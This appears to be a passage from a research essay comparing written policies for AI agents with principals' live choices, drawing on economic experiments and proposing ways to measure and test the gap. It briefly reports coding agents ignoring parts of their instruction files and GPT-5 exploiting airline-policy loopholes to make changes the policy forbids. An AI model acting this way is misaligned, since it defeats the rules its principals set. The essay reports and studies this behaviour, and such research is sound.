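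Regular revision allows a policy to improve without constant supervision. Selten's students revised their programs between tournaments, and people in the collective-risk game corrected many of their agents' errors when they could reprogram the agents for another game. How often to revise depends on how quickly mistakes build up. If a bad rule causes 20 wrong refunds a day, 140 could go out before a weekly review fixes it. Reviewing the policy after every complaint would catch the problem sooner, but the owner might rewrite the rules in anger.

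Revision can also make the instructions easier for the agent to follow. After a month of corrections, the owner could collect them into a new policy, remove rules that no longer apply, and give the agent the complete text at the start of its next session. In Canaverde's tests, models recovered most of their lost accuracy when a new rule replaced an old one, but their accuracy fell again as the conversation continued.

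## What the results predict for instructing AI agents, and how to test it

Most of the economic experiments compare people who decide for themselves at different times. Applying their results to AI agents takes an argument with several steps:

1. In some situations, people who decide in advance choose differently from people who decide in the moment.
2. A principal who writes a policy faces much the same task as a participant who fills in a strategy-method form.
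3. The stakes and the number of cases are similar enough for the same causes to operate.
4. The agent does what the principal meant by the policy.
5. A principal who corrects an agent chooses as she would under direct response.
6. Therefore, policies and corrections will differ in the same direction as advance and live choices did in the laboratory.

The experiments support the first premise for some kinds of decision. The other four premises hold only in part.

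### Where the argument can fail

The best evidence that instructing an agent is like filling in an ordinary strategy-method form comes from the ultimatum game in which people refused low offers about as often on both kinds of form. But a responder who rejects an offer loses money, while a shop owner who refuses a refund keeps it. An agent that sells used goods and can turn down a low bid is a closer match, so predictions about refusal apply better to that agent than to one that handles refunds.

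People may also apply different standards to an agent than to a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,658 people judged how socially appropriate various choices were in two economic games. Some judged a human's choices and others judged those of a language model acting for someone, and their standards differed. A principal might therefore tell an agent to do something she wouldn't do herself, whether she gives the instruction early or late.

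Participants in these games also know exactly what they can earn, whereas principals often start giving instructions before they have worked out what they want. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) proposes that an AI system should ask more questions at that stage and do more of the work once the principal's ideas are clearer.

**Are the stakes and the number of cases comparable?** *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines an airline's customer-service policy used in a test of AI agents. The policy has 24 conditional clauses. If each depended on a separate yes-or-no fact, the facts could combine in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. Many of those combinations could never occur, but nobody could specify a response to each of the rest. Cao found 15 places where the policy was silent, ambiguous or contradictory.

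The number of customers matters too. In the earlier self-image example, planning to refuse a 2-dollar offer cost the responder only 20 cents on average, because the offer had a 10 percent chance of arriving. If her agent handles 1,000 offers, about 100 will be for 2 dollars, and refusing them will cost her about 200 dollars. Unless her pride grows with the number of offers, self-image should influence her policy much less than a participant's form.

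Principals can also revise their policies. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies of thousands of software projects that found developers frequently update the instruction files for their coding agents. After a few months, a policy may include lessons from many real cases and match the principal's live choices more closely than her first draft did.

**Agents often don't carry out the policy as meant.** In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared the instruction files in 268 software projects with 6,541 changes made by coding agents. The agents complied about 60 percent of the time on average, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never.

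An agent that doesn't always follow its policy can hide a difference between that policy and the principal's live choices. Suppose a principal's policy is to refuse every low bid, but she would refuse only 60 percent of them live. If her agent follows the policy 60 percent of the time, it will refuse low bids at the same rate as she would live. Researchers therefore need to compare her live choices with the policy itself as well as with what the agent did.

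Sometimes the policy has no single correct reading. The airline's policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but allows every passenger to change cabin, so a passenger might upgrade first and then change the flight. Cao found that GPT-5 most often tried such workarounds, while Kimi-K2-Thinking tended to refuse them. Newer models may reason better, but they still have to guess what the airline wanted. Two gaps in a shop's policy from the same test caused no trouble because the shop's software blocked the disputed actions.

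Live corrections may not resemble direct responses, because many only restore the original instruction. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people stepping in when an agent chose the wrong item on a page, got stuck or overlooked a requirement such as a 100-dollar limit on shoes. Someone who repeats the price limit hasn't made a new choice in the moment. Approvals given out of habit can be just as uninformative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of plans.

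The laboratory results therefore predict what a principal would choose if she considered a case carefully better than they predict what she would let an agent do.

### Predictions by type of case

The predictions below compare a written policy with the choice a principal would make after seeing the actual case. High confidence means the experiments agree and the same cause should affect principals. Medium means the evidence mostly agrees but comes from rather different settings, and low means the evidence is limited or conflicting.

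| Type of case | Prediction | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone behaves badly and punishing them is cheap | Live choices are harsher | Games about lying and cheap punishment | Low to medium |
| Someone makes a slightly unfair offer and refusing it is costly | The policy is harsher | Chen and Schonger's laboratory ultimatum game | Low |
| Someone does the principal a favour | Live choices are more generous | Two trust games, though a third found no difference | Low to medium |
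| A simple choice comes up repeatedly | Little difference | Selling an item after practice, and repeated prisoner's dilemmas | Medium |
| An event reveals information | Live choices are more accurate | The voting game | High |
| A case is rare | No direction | Conflicting results and explanations | None |
| The principal starts from a ready-made policy | The policy stays close to the template | Cars with preset programs | Medium |

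The evidence does not support predicting which way provocation in general will shift decisions. The first two rows of the table fit some of the ultimatum results, but the experiment with more than 8,000 participants found no apparent difference in how often people rejected unfair offers, whether they decided in advance or in the moment. An agent may also report a rude message in neutral words, leaving the principal less angry than if she had read it herself.

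Similarly, a principal can return a favour only if she hears about it. Suppose a supplier works over the weekend to deliver early. If the agent reports this, the owner may want to pay a bonus that the policy doesn't mention, but she has no reason to do so if the agent records only that the goods arrived.

Practice matters for simple choices because a principal who has never handled a type of request may write a poor rule for it, even if a good rule looks simple once she has seen some examples.

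The prediction about revealing events deserves the most confidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's mood. Suppose a principal tells her agent to offer up to $8,000 for a used van, and the seller instantly accepts an opening bid of $8,000. The quick acceptance may mean the van has a fault. She would be more likely to realize this after the seller accepted than when she wrote the instructions, much as people understood a split vote only after seeing it. But realizing it then won't help her if the bid was binding.

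A principal may be careless or too strict when instructing an agent about rare cases, since neither seems likely to harm her much. But there was little sign of such carelessness in the largest experiment or in the one with large public goods groups.

A policy may also leave out a rare case, and then the agent follows its own tendencies. In the ultimatum games in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, some language models played almost as if they cared only about money, others played more like people, and some offered the other side more than half. The direction of the gap could therefore depend on which model the principal uses.

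Templates can push a policy toward or away from cooperation and honesty, so their effect relative to live choice depends on what they offer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, cites research in which delegation made people more cooperative and other research in which it led to selfishness and cheating. Cooperative presets in cars led to more cooperation, while about half the people who chose a ready-made training set in the die-roll experiment picked a dishonest one.

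### Measuring the gap

To test these predictions, researchers need a measure of how far policies depart from live choices. Suppose one group of shop owners writes refund policies and a similar group decides the same requests live. For each type of request, *p* is the share of policies that grant a refund, *l* is the share of owners who grant it live, and *f* is the share of all requests that are of this type. The first measure adds up the differences, ignoring their direction:

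frequency-weighted gap = sum of f × |p − l|.

The second measure includes *h*, the cost in dollars of a wrong decision:

harm-weighted gap = sum of f × h × |p − l|.

The following numbers are invented.

| Request | Share of requests | Refunded by policy | Refunded live | Cost of a wrong decision | Frequency-weighted gap | Harm-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened goods | 90% | 100% | 98% | $10 | 1.8 points | $0.18 |
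| Opened goods | 9% | 40% | 60% | $30 | 1.8 points | $0.54 |
| Dangerous heater, returned late | 1% | 10% | 70% | $500 | 0.6 points | $3.00 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 4.2 points | $3.72 |

The heater accounts for a seventh of the gap when weighted by frequency, but about four-fifths when weighted by harm. Comparing only overall refund rates would hide the problem, because the policies refund 93.7 percent of requests and the live owners 94.3 percent.

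Because both measures ignore direction, chance alone will make them positive. If the true rate of granting a request is 50% in both groups and each group has 80 owners, the measured rates will still differ by about 6 points on average. Researchers should estimate how large a gap chance would produce and compare their result with that.

Equal rates can also hide individual differences, as in the market-entry games. Ellis and Huang avoided this by comparing instructions and choices from the same people. Their agent given a person's written instructions was right 71 percent of the time, only 6 percentage points more than an agent given no information about the person.

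A shop owner could run a similar check by deciding 50 real refund requests without looking at the policy, then counting how many of those decisions match what the policy prescribes. If most requests are for unopened goods, a rule to refund everything would also match most of the decisions, so the owner should check the difficult requests separately. Chen and Schonger similarly suggest that experimenters run a pilot with both methods before relying on the strategy method.

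### Which choice should count

We can't assume that a policy causes harm whenever it departs from a live choice, because the live choice may be wrong. An owner who refuses a refund in anger may regret it the next day. The policy may be no better, because an owner who wrote a strict deadline may never have considered a customer returning a dangerous heater late.

It is also possible that neither choice is a mistake. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) describes a lottery with ten red tickets and ten blue tickets, only one of which will win. Household A already holds all the red tickets, and someone else has to divide the blue ones between A and household B. In an experiment on choices like this, the most common pattern was to give B all the blue tickets, which makes the chances equal, but to divide them evenly after learning that a blue ticket had won.

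When Andreoni and colleagues asked for a complete plan in advance, many people wrote the later change into it, even though the change looks inconsistent. It gives Household A a 75 percent chance overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), because A wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue. People who tended to switch were also more likely to want to keep that option open. The researchers conclude that the most common attitude is a stable wish to treat people equally at whatever point one has to decide.

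About 40 percent of all participants preferred to commit to their first choice, and about 30 percent preferred to stay flexible. But the people most eager to commit were the least likely to switch, so many of them may only have wanted to avoid answering twice.

According to *On choice inconsistency*, an outsider can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is the error, and the person who made them may not consider either an error. Ferreira's *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes inconsistent choices that people endorse from those they consider mistakes. This suggests a third standard, the choice a principal endorses after seeing both her policy and her live decision.

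Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried a similar procedure with lotteries. Participants first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then chose between lotteries. They could reconsider any conflict between their rules and their choices, and many revised their choices to fit the rules. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also let people reconsider inconsistent choices, and think this gives a better measure of what people want.

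But people may revise a choice because an experimenter has just pointed out that it breaks a rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) cites critics who think Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure may exaggerate how much people care about such rules. It also describes research by Humphrey and Kruse in which participants often kept their rule-breaking choices and considered them reasonable.

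Telling an owner that a refund "violates your policy" could have the same effect. A fairer review would take place at least a day later and show the two answers in random order, without saying which came from the policy. The owner could pick either one, give a new answer or explain why the case was an exception. The delay would still favour calm judgement, so researchers could have some owners do the review just after getting another rude message. If those owners endorsed different answers from the rest, the review would not have found a settled wish.

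An agent may have to decide whether to follow a person's instructions or their past choices. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a person's instructions and a record of that person's choices. When the two pointed to different answers, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. People who don't say which should take priority may get different results if they change models.

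### An experiment that separates the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of timing from the effect of using an agent by assigning people at random to five groups in an ultimatum game:

| Group | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Advance, self | Fills in an answer for every possible offer |
| Live, self | Sees the offer and answers it |
| Advance, agent | Fills in the same form for an agent to carry out |
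| Live, agent | Sees the offer and tells the agent how to answer |
| Correction | Sees the offer and the agent's draft answer, which she can change |

All groups should face the same mix of offers, which could come from earlier players, and should know how likely each offer is. The agent should be a simple program that applies answers exactly, because misreadings would get mixed up with the effect of timing. A later version could use a language model and plain-language instructions to see how much misreadings matter. Researchers could also use a trust game to study favours and the voting game to study events that reveal information.

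In the correction group, a coin toss should decide whether the draft accepts or rejects the offer. Suppose 70 percent of people accept a low offer when they instruct an agent live, while in the correction group 85 percent accept it after seeing a draft that accepts and 55 percent after seeing a draft that rejects. The correction group's average would also be 70 percent, so correction would look the same as live instruction even though the draft had changed many people's answers.

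The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates.

- For 80 percent against 60 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 people per group.
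- For 80 percent against 75 percent, it is 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 people per group.

The correction group should be twice as large, so that each kind of draft has enough people. The whole experiment would then need about 480 people to detect the larger difference and 6,600 to detect the smaller one. If two methods both have a true acceptance rate of 80 percent, researchers need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the methods are equivalent, meaning that their rates differ by less than 5 points.

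Testing whether timing matters less when people use an agent takes more participants. Suppose acceptance rises from 60 percent in advance to 80 percent live when people act for themselves, but only from 60 to 70 percent when they use an agent. Detecting that 10-point difference between the two effects would take about 670 people in each of the four groups.

These figures include only people who answer the offer under study. If one offer in ten is low, a live group needs 800 people to produce 80 answers to low offers.

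### The closest existing studies

De Melo and colleagues' 2018 ultimatum experiment had three of the five groups. It lacked people who saw the offer and then instructed an agent, and people who corrected a draft. More recent studies cover other parts of the design:

- RC Trust's experiments compare people who play for themselves with people who delegate, but don't separate using an agent from deciding early.
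- Terrucha and colleagues let people reprogram their agents between games but not correct them during one.
- Zhu and colleagues let people edit an AI advisor's proposals, but participants never wrote a policy.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing a policy with corrections. In the study, 24 people built spreadsheets with an AI agent in two ways. In one, the agent asked questions and wrote a plan that the person could edit before work began. In the other, it started at once and the person refined the result. People made fewer refinements after planning and preferred working that way, but the finished spreadsheets were similar. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in quality. The agent also helped write the plan, so the results don't show how well people plan by themselves.

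Ellis and Huang's experiment would probably be the easiest to extend. The researchers didn't tell participants that their instructions would be compared with their later choices, so participants had less reason to match the two just to be consistent. A new version could replace the gambles with offers from other people and add a group that corrects an agent's drafts.
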